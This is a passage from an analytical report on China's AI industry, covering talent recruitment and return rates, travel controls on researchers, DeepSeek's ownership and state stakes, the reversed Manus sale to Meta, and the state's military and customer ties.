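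China can afford the losses. Rhodium estimates that even in 2027 AI will account for only about 1.5 to 2 per cent of the country's investment. Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) argues that China's real danger is too little AI investment, held back by scarce chips, weak demand, and cheap labour that gives companies less reason to automate. Local lenders face a more immediate risk. More than half of the new computing centres in the first half of 2026 involved lease financing, in which a leasing company buys equipment and rents it to the operator. When a Sichuan company that had raised cash this way went bankrupt, 15 leasing companies lost money.

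Electric cars also took a long time, with BYD overtaking Tesla ten years after the boom began in 2015. If guidance funds do for AI what they did for electric cars, China could end up with cheap robots, full order books and a strong position in many export markets. Frontier models are different because the state has so far paid only a small part of their cost.

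## Whether China gets and keeps the researchers it wants

China now keeps most of the AI researchers it educates. A small but growing number of those who left are returning, including some senior people from American labs. China attracts very few foreign researchers. The state's recruitment schemes explain only part of this. Since 2025, officials have also begun to limit which researchers may travel.

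### The recruitment schemes

China has launched more than 200 talent programmes, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program*. Typically, an official body gives a researcher abroad a personal payment and research money, and a Chinese university, institute or company provides the job. The table lists three national schemes, a city scheme and a recent visa.

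| Scheme | Who runs it | Who qualifies | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand Talents (2008) | The Party's Organisation Department, with several ministries | Senior researchers, executives and entrepreneurs abroad, usually under 55 | A one-off payment of 1 million yuan, research money and help with housing |
| Young Thousand Talents (first awards in 2011) | The same bodies | Researchers aged 40 or under who will work in China full time | 500,000 yuan tax-free, plus 1 to 3 million yuan to start a laboratory |
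| Qiming (public knowledge since 2023) | MIIT | Researchers with doctorates, in fields that include chips and other sensitive technologies | A signing payment of 3 to 5 million yuan and help with buying a home |
| Peacock Plan (Shenzhen, from about 2011) | The city government | Experts from abroad in industries the city favours | From 2016, an allowance of 1.6 to 3 million yuan |
| K visa (October 2025) | The national immigration authorities | Young foreigners with a background in science or technology | Long stays and repeated entry without a sponsor, but no money |

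The Thousand Talents program sought people who had already built reputations abroad. It had about 7,000 participants by 2017, according to a US Senate investigation. Some kept their foreign posts and spent only a few months a year in China. American officials came to see this arrangement as a way of taking research out of the United States.

The youth branch sought researchers who would move permanently. It offered about $74,000 for the researcher and at least $148,000 for the laboratory, according to Inside Higher Ed. The South China Morning Post's *China's return incentive scheme lures young scientists* gives the age limit. Universities now also recruit through the National Natural Science Foundation's overseas fund for young scientists, according to *The returnees* (Liu, 2026).

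In August 2023, Reuters described Qiming as a replacement for Thousand Talents and reported that many of those selected had studied at top American universities. The government does not publish their names, so outsiders can't say how many people Qiming has recruited.

Kwan's *The Wave of Chinese Researchers Returning Home under the Trump Administration* lists city schemes in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. He expects the K visa to help people of Chinese origin who have taken another nationality, along with other foreigners. But the visa only makes moving easier, and its holders still have to find work.

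### What the youth programme achieved

The best evidence on any of these schemes comes from Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang, who published a study of the youth programme in the journal *Science* in January 2023. They examined the first four groups of awardees, 721 people from 2011 to 2013. Of these, 339 had gone to college in China, taken a doctorate abroad, accepted the offer and then worked in China for at least five years. Another 73 turned the offer down and stayed overseas. (Stanford SCCEI puts the first group at 399, but the caption of the study's own chart, which Yirka (2023), in *China's Young Thousand Talents program found to be largely successful*, reproduces, has 339.)

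The researchers compared the returnees with 419 Chinese scientists who had earned similar degrees in the same fields at the same foreign universities in about the same years, but had stayed at universities abroad. They measured how each group's output changed over time, so that the result would not simply reflect who had published more to begin with.

According to Stanford SCCEI's summary of the results, returnees published 27 per cent more papers than their counterparts after the move, and they also published more in high-impact journals. They published 144 per cent more papers as last author, the position usually given to the head of the laboratory.

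Funding and team size explained most of the second gap, in last-author papers. Returnees had 2.4 times as many of these papers as their counterparts, but 1.4 times as many once the researchers allowed for both factors. China had given capable young scientists their own laboratories at an age when many of their counterparts still worked in someone else's.

The programme was less successful at recruiting the researchers it presumably wanted most. Those who declined its offers had been publishing 2.93 papers a year and receiving about $30,000 a year in research grants, compared with 2.39 papers and about $4,400 for those who accepted. Those who declined also had much less to gain from the offer of a laboratory, because 89 per cent of them already held a faculty post abroad, compared with 14 per cent of those who accepted. The returnees still ranked in the top 15 per cent of early-career researchers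 with Chinese surnames in the United States.

The study may overstate the programme's success, because the researchers counted only returnees who stayed for five years and so excluded anyone who did badly and left sooner. It is also a poor guide to AI, since returnees gained most in chemistry and the life sciences, where research needs large teams and a lot of equipment. AI researchers need computing power and experience with very large models, and companies have most of both. The largest start-up grant, 3 million yuan (about $450,000), would not buy one advanced Nvidia server at Chinese resale prices.

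Returnees can also improve the work of people around them. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* summarises a 2026 working paper on chemistry, physics and the life sciences. In those fields, the number of scientists returning each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. When local scientists wrote their first paper with a returnee, the quality of their work, measured by citations, rose by about 8 per cent that year and about 15 per cent within three years. The local scientists had all worked with co-authors outside China before, so the gain probably came from something specific to returnees.

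Returning chemists did better than similar scientists who stayed in the United States, while returning life scientists did worse. The data do not cover AI, but a similar effect seems likely there, because someone who has trained a large model can save colleagues from repeating expensive mistakes.

### Where China's AI researchers end up

Studies of AI researchers appear to contradict one another, mainly because they count different people. Most start with people who published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and many treat the country where someone earned their first degree as that person's country of origin.

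**Established researchers in America.** Qian's figure of 87 out of 100 comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), which took the 100 people from a sample of authors at the 2019 conference and checked in 2025 where each worked. Ten had gone to China and three to other countries. Because the sample was so small, the return rate in a larger group could easily have been anywhere from about 6 to 17 per cent.

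The ten who went to China have been unusually influential. Two, including Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

**People who studied abroad.** The Economist looked at the Chinese authors at each conference who had a graduate degree from another country. According to Liu, the share who had returned to China rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025.

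Both results can be right. The researchers Sheehan and Zhuang studied were already settled in America in 2019, whereas the 2025 authors include recent graduates who went straight home and people who studied outside the United States. Chinese institutions also publish far more at NeurIPS than they did in 2019, so a researcher who returns is now more likely to appear in the count. The return rate has probably risen, but mainly among younger people who were less settled abroad.

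China's education ministry reported a return rate of 82.5 per cent for students overall in 2019, while about 83 per cent of recent Chinese doctoral graduates in the United States have stayed there. The ministry's figure covers students at every level, most of whom don't take doctorates. Kwan's numbers show that it is also the 580,300 students who came home in 2019 divided by the 703,500 who left that year, so it doesn't follow any group of students over time.

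The largest change is that more researchers educated in China stay there. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, covers more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference. Of those with a first degree from China, 69 per cent worked there, up from 57 per cent three years earlier. Over the same period, the share of all authors working in China rose from 27 to 41 per cent, while the share working in the United States fell from 46 to 34 per cent.

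About 4,100 of these authors worked in China, and 97 per cent of them had taken their first degree there, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. The 97 per cent includes returnees such as Yang, who went to college in Beijing and took his doctorate in Pittsburgh.

But most of them probably hadn't. In the 2022 edition of the same project, 90 per cent of researchers who went to graduate school in China stayed there to work, and 80 per cent of those who went to graduate school in the United States stayed there, according to MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China’s AI talent pool* (2024). Where someone goes to graduate school is therefore a good predictor of where they will work, and fewer of China's best students now choose the United States. At Tsinghua University, the share of engineers applying to American institutions fell from 50 per cent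 before 2020 to 20 per cent in 2026, according to InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα* (2026).

DeepSeek shows what a company can do with researchers trained in China. It hired many young graduates and interns from Tsinghua, Peking University and similar places, according to China Digital Times' *Geopolitical Currents Dissuade Chinese Tech Talent Emigres* (2025). A talent programme for researchers abroad was irrelevant to most of them.

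Only about 3 per cent of the authors working in China, a little over 120 people, took their first degree outside China. Some of them may be Chinese citizens who went to college abroad, so the number of foreigners could be even lower.

A much-quoted ratio of 30 to 1 describes this group. In October 2026, The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States, only one in China had "made the opposite journey". IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* then said that one person had moved from the United States to China, which makes it sound as though almost no Chinese researchers go home.

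Ma and Yang's ratio compares people with a Chinese first degree who work in the United States with people with an American first degree who work in China. It leaves out returnees who went to college in China, such as Yang Zhilin.

The ratio also overstates how much more attractive America is, because China produces many more researchers. In the 2025 data, 5,903 authors had a first degree from China and 1,369 had one from the United States. Adjusting for this difference, a researcher who went to college in China was about seven times as likely to work in the United States as one who went to college in America was to work in China. The same calculation for 2022, when the raw ratio was 46 to 1, gives about twenty times. These figures mean that at most about 60 of the American-educated authors worked in China in 2025, so a few dozen moves could change the ratio a lot.

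The data also don't show when anyone moved. Yingyi Ma, a sociologist at Syracuse University, points out in Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc khó thu hút nhân tài AI nước ngoài* that most of the researchers in America decided to study or work there years ago. The effects of recent American visa restrictions may take years to show up.

A more basic problem with counting conference authors is that it doesn't measure experience well. A NeurIPS author may be a doctoral student with one good idea, while many of the people who train frontier models publish little because their employers want to keep the methods secret. China's lead in authors shows that its labs have many able people to hire from, but it doesn't show that they have the most experienced staff.

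**Senior people from American labs.** More than 30 high-level researchers moved from the United States to China in the year to April 2026, up from fewer than ten the year before, according to recruiters' figures reported by InfoCom and the Financial Times. Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind for ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, where he became chief AI scientist. Zhou Hao, who had led work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for Google's Gemini models, joined Alibaba in January 2026.

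Recruiters earn money from such moves, so they have a reason to talk up the trend. Thirty people are very few compared with the thousands of conference authors. But Chinese labs are short of people who have seen how a leading American lab trains its models, and a few in senior posts could make a real difference. These hires are probably the most important gain China has made from abroad and the hardest to measure.

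### Why some of them go back

Companies now do much of the recruiting. When Meta announced in April 2026 that it would lay off 10 per cent of its staff, a Beijing headhunter named Allen Sun quickly booked a trip to California. Some of his clients let him promise salaries that match or exceed Silicon Valley pay, according to Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China*.

This and Qian's figure of about an eighth of American pay can both be right if the best offers go to very few people. A postdoctoral researcher in Singapore told Liu of management jobs at leading technology companies paying 2 to 3 million yuan a year, or roughly $300,000 to $450,000. That buys a lot in a Chinese city, but Meta was offering some researchers packages of $100 million in 2025. Competition within China is also raising pay. ByteDance has given its AI staff special stock options, and a robotics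 start-up advertised an $18 million salary for a chief scientist, according to Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up*.

Researchers have reasons besides money to work in China. In 2023, Pan Zizheng turned down the chance to stay at Nvidia and joined DeepSeek, which was then almost unknown. People in the industry told the news site Rest of World that researchers like him want to be near their families and to get important work early in their careers. Good Chinese labs can now also offer research at or near the frontier, which hardly any could do ten years ago.

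The state has had clearer successes with people who want to build an institution. Zhu Songchun had lived in the United States for 28 years when the Beijing city government invited him back in 2020, and he set up an institute for general AI. Liu, citing The Guardian, reports that he told a friend China had given him resources he could never have got in America. Public and private recruitment can overlap, since a city may subsidise a returnee's housing or own part of the company that hires him.

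American policy has also helped China. In 2025 the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners, and proposed deep cuts to research budgets. *In the race to attract the world's smartest minds, China is gaining* (McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong, 2025) quotes Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, as saying that Chinese universities regarded such changes as "a gift from Trump". It also reports that at least 85 scientists had left American jobs to work full time at Chinese research institutions since the start of 2024, although only a few were AI specialists.

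No study separates the effects of state schemes, company offers and American policy on AI researchers. The timing suggests that the schemes alone were not enough. By 2019, Thousand Talents had been running for 11 years, but only 12 per cent of the foreign-educated authors in the Economist's data had returned to China. The return rate more than doubled over the next six years, as Chinese labs improved and life in America became less certain for Chinese researchers.

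### Theft and the China Initiative

Some knowledge has reached China illegally. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files on the company's AI chips and supercomputers while he was setting up a company in China. He applied to a Shanghai talent plan and told its organisers he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. One conviction is little evidence of how common such theft is, and most people who join talent programmes break no law.

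American prosecutors had earlier pursued a much wider range of cases. In 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative to fight economic espionage, but many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed funding or foreign posts. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese descent, according to Kwan. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2022. Prosecutors won some cases, including one against the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who had lied about his part in Thousand Talents. The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022.

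The initiative probably drove more scientists to China than it stopped from helping China. *Overseas scholars drawn to China's scientific clout, funding* (Teng, 2026) cites a study that found departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 per cent after the initiative began. The pandemic and better jobs in China may explain part of the increase. In a survey from the winter of 2021–22, 61 per cent of Chinese scientists and engineers in the United States said they were considering leaving, far more than have left. In July 2025 members of Congress called for reviving the initiative.

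### From attracting researchers to holding them

For years Beijing has restricted travel by nuclear scientists, some university researchers and executives of state companies, which often hold their senior managers' passports. Beijing has now extended such controls to private AI companies.

In early 2025 Chinese officials advised leading AI researchers and founders not to visit the United States, but did not ban them from going. The officials were worried about leaks, technology theft and American recruiting, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. Some engineers at private companies already had to report their travel plans.

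By May 2026, Chinese government agencies had told some founders, researchers and executives at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek to seek approval before going abroad, according to a Bloomberg report carried in The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer.

The report relies on unnamed sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many people need approval. According to Báo Mới, the New York Times later reported that the authorities had also tightened travel restrictions on the spouses and children of some AI entrepreneurs and researchers. Officials investigating the sale of the start-up Manus to Meta had separately barred two Manus founders from leaving China.

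MiroMind, an AI company with staff in and outside China, had arranged work visas in Japan and Singapore for some of its Chinese researchers so they could use computing power there. Such arrangements became politically sensitive after the Manus case, and regulators warned MiroMind in March 2026. Chen Tianqiao, who backs the company, then separated its Chinese and foreign operations, banned them from sharing code and reduced staff movement, Liu reports.

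Formal rules followed on 15 September 2026. Chinese law already let officials stop citizens from leaving on national security grounds, but the new border regulations are more specific. If a citizen commits an illegal act abroad that endangers national security, officials can impose an exit ban of six months to three years, starting when the person returns to China. They can also ban someone from leaving for breaking the rules on technology exports or imports in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026). Officials don't have to notify the person if doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so someone could learn of a ban only at the airport.

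The week before the rules took effect, the Cyberspace Administration tried to calm worries about them. It said the rules were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activity and would not affect ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel. The text of the rules supports this, because both grounds require the person to have broken a law.

But Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, warns that officials define national security so broadly that people could easily face a ban without the basic protections the regulations promise. The rules on technology exports may also become stricter. If the October 2026 draft takes effect, a researcher who takes unpublished methods for large models to a job abroad could be breaking those rules. The approval system reported in May is stricter in one respect, because it applies even to people who have done nothing wrong.

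Dai Mingjie, a researcher at South China University of Technology, defends the controls as "defensive and limited" and says that great powers increasingly screen important people and technology. The argument has some merit, because the United States has since October 2022 required its citizens to get a licence before they help develop or make advanced chips in China. But that rule restricts their work there and leaves them free to travel.

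Damien Ma thinks rewards keep researchers far better than restrictions do. A Chinese researcher at Google who is considering going home now has to weigh the risk that she may not be able to leave again, perhaps even for a conference or to visit a child at an American university. The more valuable she is, the more likely she is to need permission to travel. The controls could therefore put off the senior people whom the talent programmes and company recruiters are trying to win back.

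It is too early to test this, because the return figures mostly describe decisions made before the restrictions. For the same reason, the restrictions cannot explain much of the rise in the share of Chinese researchers who stay in China. Better jobs at home and obstacles in America are more likely causes.

Beijing may decide that it can accept losing senior returnees. It gains only a few dozen a year and has thousands of home-educated researchers, so it could lose many returnees and still have a large workforce. The greater danger is that ambitious students will go abroad before they become important enough for anyone to stop them. An early sign would be a renewed rise, from 20 per cent, in the share of Tsinghua engineers applying to American universities.

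## How state backing differs from ordinary commercial competition

Private owners control most of China's AI companies, and commercial money pays for most of their work on models. American AI companies also have powerful investors, government customers and limits on whom they may sell to. State backing therefore differs from ordinary competition only if it gives the party-state a kind of control that an investor or customer would not normally have. The table compares DeepSeek and OpenAI on five questions that help to test this.

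| Question | DeepSeek | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the capital, and what return do they want? | The founder, Chinese technology and battery companies, private funds and state-owned groups; most hope to profit from a share listing | Microsoft, SoftBank, Nvidia and other private investors, with some money from Abu Dhabi's government; they also want a profit |
| Who votes? | The founder controls nearly all the votes, and a state fund has a few | A non-profit foundation appoints the board |
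| Who may buy the company? | Nobody whom Beijing opposes, which in practice excludes Americans | Nobody whom Washington opposes, which in practice excludes Chinese buyers |
| What can the state compel? | Its powers are broad, and no independent court limits them | Its powers are considerable, but the company can challenge them in court |
| Who are the large customers? | DeepSeek publishes no accounts; state-owned companies and the army use its models | Consumers and businesses; the government supplies a small part of revenue |

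### Who owns DeepSeek

For almost three years, Liang Wenfeng funded DeepSeek through his hedge fund and turned outside investors away. In April 2026 he raised his direct holding from 1 to 34 per cent. Including his indirect stake, he was entitled to 84.29 per cent of the company's value and held all the votes, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*.

In June Liang let outsiders invest through a partnership that he manages. They received no voting rights and agreed not to sell for five years. Liang himself supplied about 20 billion of the roughly 51 billion yuan raised, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion.

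The National AI Fund invested only about 980 million yuan, or roughly $150 million, but got better terms. It was the only outside investor to buy shares directly from DeepSeek, keep its voting rights and avoid the lock-up, according to a report by The Information summarised in The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. Reuters could not verify that report, but a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint also describes the partnership and the fund's direct investment. The Journal's sources say the fund had at one point planned to lead the round.

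DeepSeek never announced the price of its shares, but Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker that invested in it indirectly, had to tell the stock exchange that a fund it had invested in paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265 per cent of DeepSeek. That values the company at about 351 billion yuan, as AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* reports. At that price, the state fund's 980 million yuan would buy about 0.28 per cent. This assumes that the state fund paid the same price for shares with the same economic rights. The filing doesn't confirm this, but another investor, Jiuan Medical, disclosed a purchase at nearly the same valuation.

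The fund's 0.28 per cent stake gives it little voting power, but Chinese company law gives direct shareholders a right to see a company's minutes and financial reports, so the fund may learn more about DeepSeek than other investors do. The exception made for the fund also shows that Liang could impose terms on Tencent that he did not, or could not, impose on the state.

DeepSeek raised about 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) in October. State-linked investors supplied 27 per cent of the money, up from 2 per cent in June, according to figures from The Information cited in World Journal's *DeepSeek第2輪千億融資 騰訊寧王領跑 引30家投資人入場*. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, and CITIC Securities, a state-owned broker, each put in 8 billion yuan.

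These investors also hold their shares through a partnership, which owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The October price valued the whole company at about 615.5 billion yuan. In *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 calculated Liang's stake from company records. The other stakes below are estimates.

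| Investor | Money in both rounds | Approximate stake after October |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 billion yuan | 67.4% |
| State-linked investors together | 29.5 billion yuan | 4.9% |
| Tencent | 20 billion yuan | 4.0% |
| CATL and its chairman | 15 billion yuan | 2.8% |

The estimates assume that all investors in a round paid the same price, and that the October share issue reduced each earlier holding by about 17 per cent. The state's 4.9 per cent stake consists of about 0.2 per cent left from June and 4.6 per cent bought in October (figures are rounded). According to another account, the state provided "over a fifth" of the October money, which would lower its total stake to around 3.7 per cent.

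The National AI Fund may have bought more shares in October. The partnership accounts for about 104.5 billion of the 105.5 billion yuan that went into DeepSeek, so roughly 1 billion must have come from outside it. The fund is the most likely source because it already owned shares directly, but no report confirms this.

The state's economic interest in DeepSeek is probably somewhat larger than 4.9 per cent, because an affiliate of SMIC, in which the Big Fund owns shares, also took part, and privately run venture funds often manage government money. These indirect holdings would not give officials more votes in the company.

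Liang's 67.4 per cent is just over two-thirds, the share of votes that Chinese law requires to change a company's charter, raise new capital or merge. He also owns 99 per cent of the firm that manages the October partnership, so he probably directs nearly all the remaining votes. He can decide what DeepSeek researches, whom it hires and which models it publishes without asking his investors. According to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, investors received little information and had almost no room to negotiate. Some state investors stayed out because of the partnership.

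The state has more influence over DeepSeek than its shareholder votes suggest, because DeepSeek needs things that state bodies provide. The company has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a share sale in Shanghai, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*, and the sale will need official approval. Two of its investors, China Mobile and China Telecom, run some of the country's largest data centres. Officials could put pressure on Liang by delaying the listing or limiting his access to computing power, without having to win a shareholder vote.

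### Whether the money behaves differently

Some people expect a state-backed lab to be able to ignore profit for longer than a privately funded one. DeepSeek's managers have told investors they will put research ahead of short-term commercialisation, according to Fortune (2026). But most of those investors are private companies and funds, and some have pressed DeepSeek to find more ways to charge for its products.

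Private investors in America have been patient too. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic $65 billion in May, according to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*. DeepSeek's two rounds come to about $23 billion, of which state-linked investors supplied perhaps $4.4 billion. The state money helps DeepSeek compete, but it is far less than private investors have put into its American rivals.

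The National AI Fund's exemption is the unusual part of Liang's arrangement, because investors also go without votes outside China. Amazon and Google put billions into Anthropic without getting votes while it was privately owned, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta through special shares. Liang's arrangement is stricter, but an American founder with enough eager investors could have asked for something similar.

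### The state as a minority shareholder

DeepSeek fits a wider pattern. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, legal scholars Cheng and Lim (2025) studied 15 companies that the government named as national AI champions between 2017 and 2019. State ownership averaged 6.17 per cent, and ten of the 15 had none. They conclude that the state usually influences these companies as a minority shareholder and leaves daily management to private owners.

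State ownership varied widely around the average. State shareholders owned 41.6 per cent of Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras, and 23.7 per cent of Yitu, a facial-recognition company. Cheng and Lim write that the state owns shares in only three of the companies, but they list holdings in five. Their list also predates the newer labs, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

A small stake can come with substantial rights. China Mobile, a state company, agreed in 2012 to buy 15 per cent of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company. In return, iFlytek gave it a seat each on the board, the supervisory board and a new committee that advises on research priorities and large investments. China Mobile also promised not to raise its stake without the controlling shareholders' consent. It has since invested 8 billion yuan in DeepSeek, where it reportedly has no vote. State shareholders evidently have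 to bargain, and a founder with many willing investors can get much better terms.

Cheng and Lim think state directors make companies more alert to what officials want, even when nobody gives an order. This is plausible, but they tried to explain how the influence works, not measure it. Testing the claim would require knowing what companies such as iFlytek would have done without a state director on the board.

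### Manus and the right to sell a company

The party-state can decide who may own a company without holding shares in it. Xiao Hong, Ji Yichao and Zhang Tao started Manus in China, where they built an AI agent that can do market research, write code and analyse data. In 2025 they moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore. That December, Meta announced it was buying the company for more than $2 billion.

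Chinese authorities soon began an investigation and barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April 2026 Beijing demanded that the parties cancel the deal. By then Tencent and other early investors had been paid, and Manus employees were working in Meta's Singapore offices, according to The Straits Times' *Manus weighs raising $1.3b to unwind Meta takeover*.

Meta and Manus were both outside China, so Beijing could not send officials to stop the sale. But it had power over the founders, and Meta earned more than $18 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024. No public evidence shows which kind of pressure mattered more.

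Meta had begun to unwind the purchase by June. It cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to wind the product down (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). On 11 August, Manus announced that it was becoming independent again to "comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". It warned that some users might lose their data (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

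Manus recovered quickly. In October it raised more than $500 million and was reopening its Beijing office (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). The government had reversed a completed sale between two foreign companies, though it had not seized Manus or forced the founders to sell it to a state company. Other Chinese founders now know that moving to Singapore may not protect them.

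The case also affects how founders raise money. Founders who had signed buy-back clauses could once hope to pay their investors by selling to an American company. Without that option, they depend more on listing shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which requires Chinese regulators' consent.

Beijing has also begun to control who may invest. The Straits Times reports that it has decided to bar ByteDance, Moonshot and other large technology companies from taking American capital without approval. Because this comes from a press report rather than a published rule, outsiders don't know what share of a company an American could buy or on what grounds officials would refuse. DeepSeek seems to have been careful about its investors anyway. World Journal's *DeepSeek完成首輪融資 估值在中國AI新創企業中最高* reported that the company checked who was behind each fund investing in its June round, to keep its shares from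 reaching unknown owners.

### Special shares, Party committees and the intelligence law

Foreign critics often cite three other ways the party-state can direct a private company. In each case, the rules allow the state to do more than anyone has shown it has done.

Special management shares, better known as golden shares, are small stakes, often 1 per cent, that carry extra rights. Party leaders proposed them for state media companies in 2013. Cheng and Lim write that the shares can give a state investor a veto over investments and the appointment of executives. A fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration has bought such stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and appointed one of its three directors.

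The purchases and the board seat are well documented, but no public record shows a state director using a veto to change an AI project. Most of the known state stakes are in companies that publish news or video, which suggests that officials mainly wanted to control content.

The Chinese Communist Party's constitution requires a Party organisation in any company with at least three Party members, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. Its formal powers depend on who owns the company. In state-owned companies, the Party committee discusses and decides major matters. In private companies, its formal role is to promote Party policy and see that the company obeys the law, not to choose the research programme.

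Most large Chinese technology companies have a Communist Party committee. It is harder to find out what these committees do, because companies don't publish the minutes. A committee of junior staff who organise study sessions is very different from one led by a senior executive, who may hear early what officials want and pass it on.

Founders often have political ties. Pony Ma (Ma Huateng) of Tencent, Robin Li of Baidu and Liu Qiangdong of the online retailer JD.com have held seats in the national legislature or its advisory body. Cheng and Lim treat these posts as a channel for state influence. The posts may also help the founders, who can use them to ask for favourable rules.

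Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep any secrets they learn from it. Article 14 lets the intelligence services ask for help. Anyone who obstructs them can face up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

The law could plausibly cover a request for an unpublished model or for users' conversations. No public case shows the intelligence services using it to get either from an AI developer. This is only slightly reassuring, since a company that received such a request would have to keep it secret. Jeremy Daum, a Yale scholar of Chinese law, argues that foreigners pay too much attention to the law, because a government that no court can restrain could get the same help without it.

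Beijing often does better with rewards than with orders. Cheng and Lim find that local governments steer AI companies with subsidies, tax relief and cheap land. These governments also enforce some rules loosely in new fields, and companies help shape the rules that will apply to them. These methods probably work best on young companies that need the money. They should matter less to DeepSeek, which has just raised $23 billion, unless the reward is something it cannot buy elsewhere, such as scarce chips.

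### The government and the army as customers

A company that depends on one large customer has good reason to build what that customer wants. In China that customer may also be an investor and a regulator. China Mobile and China Telecom, for example, own shares in DeepSeek and have offered its models through their cloud services since early 2025. DeepSeek publishes no accounts, so outsiders can't tell how much of its revenue comes from the state.

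Cheng and Lim doubt that government customers give AI companies the data advantage that many researchers assume. They examined contracts and regulations and found tight limits on how companies may use government data. Companies often work with public, synthetic or privately collected data instead. Beraja and his colleagues, by contrast, found that facial-recognition companies produced more commercial software after winning police contracts in areas with many cameras.

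The two findings may be compatible, because Beraja and his colleagues measured what companies produced, while Cheng and Lim read the rules companies were supposed to follow. A company can learn from police work without keeping the footage, and some companies may break their contracts.

Foreign governments worry most about Chinese AI companies' military customers. Military-civil fusion is the party-state's policy of moving technology, people and equipment between civilian companies and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and the 2017 AI plan includes it. The policy encourages companies to work with the military and assigns officials to bring them together. It doesn't by itself oblige a company to accept a military contract, although a 2010 law allows the state to requisition civilian property when it mobilises for war.

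Military contracts show how state backing works in peacetime. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a CSET paper, draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and their research institutes were among the leading suppliers. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were newer suppliers with no declared state ownership.

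The Chinese army therefore buys AI from private companies, as the policy intends. The notices don't show that the army forced any company to sell, and a young company may simply have wanted the money. They also leave out secret contracts, so they are a poor guide to the army's most advanced work.

In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services and would probably continue to do so. The official said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in military and defence-industry purchasing records. Reuters could not verify the claims. A mention in a purchasing record doesn't prove that DeepSeek took part, because anyone can download its open-weight models and an army supplier could build on them without asking the company. Chinese military researchers had earlier done the same with Meta's Llama model.

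### The objection that Washington does the same

American officials also buy shares in companies, block investments and pay for military AI. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised Intel in grants. That percentage is about twice the Chinese state's estimated share of DeepSeek. Two weeks before the deal, President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign over his ties to China.

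The US government took no board seat at Intel and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It got stronger rights at US Steel in June 2025, when it received a golden share as a condition of allowing a Japanese company to buy the steelmaker. The president can use that share to veto plant closures or a move of the headquarters. American practice is therefore closer to China's use of special management shares than it once was. But Intel and US Steel don't develop frontier AI models, and the US government isn't known to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic.

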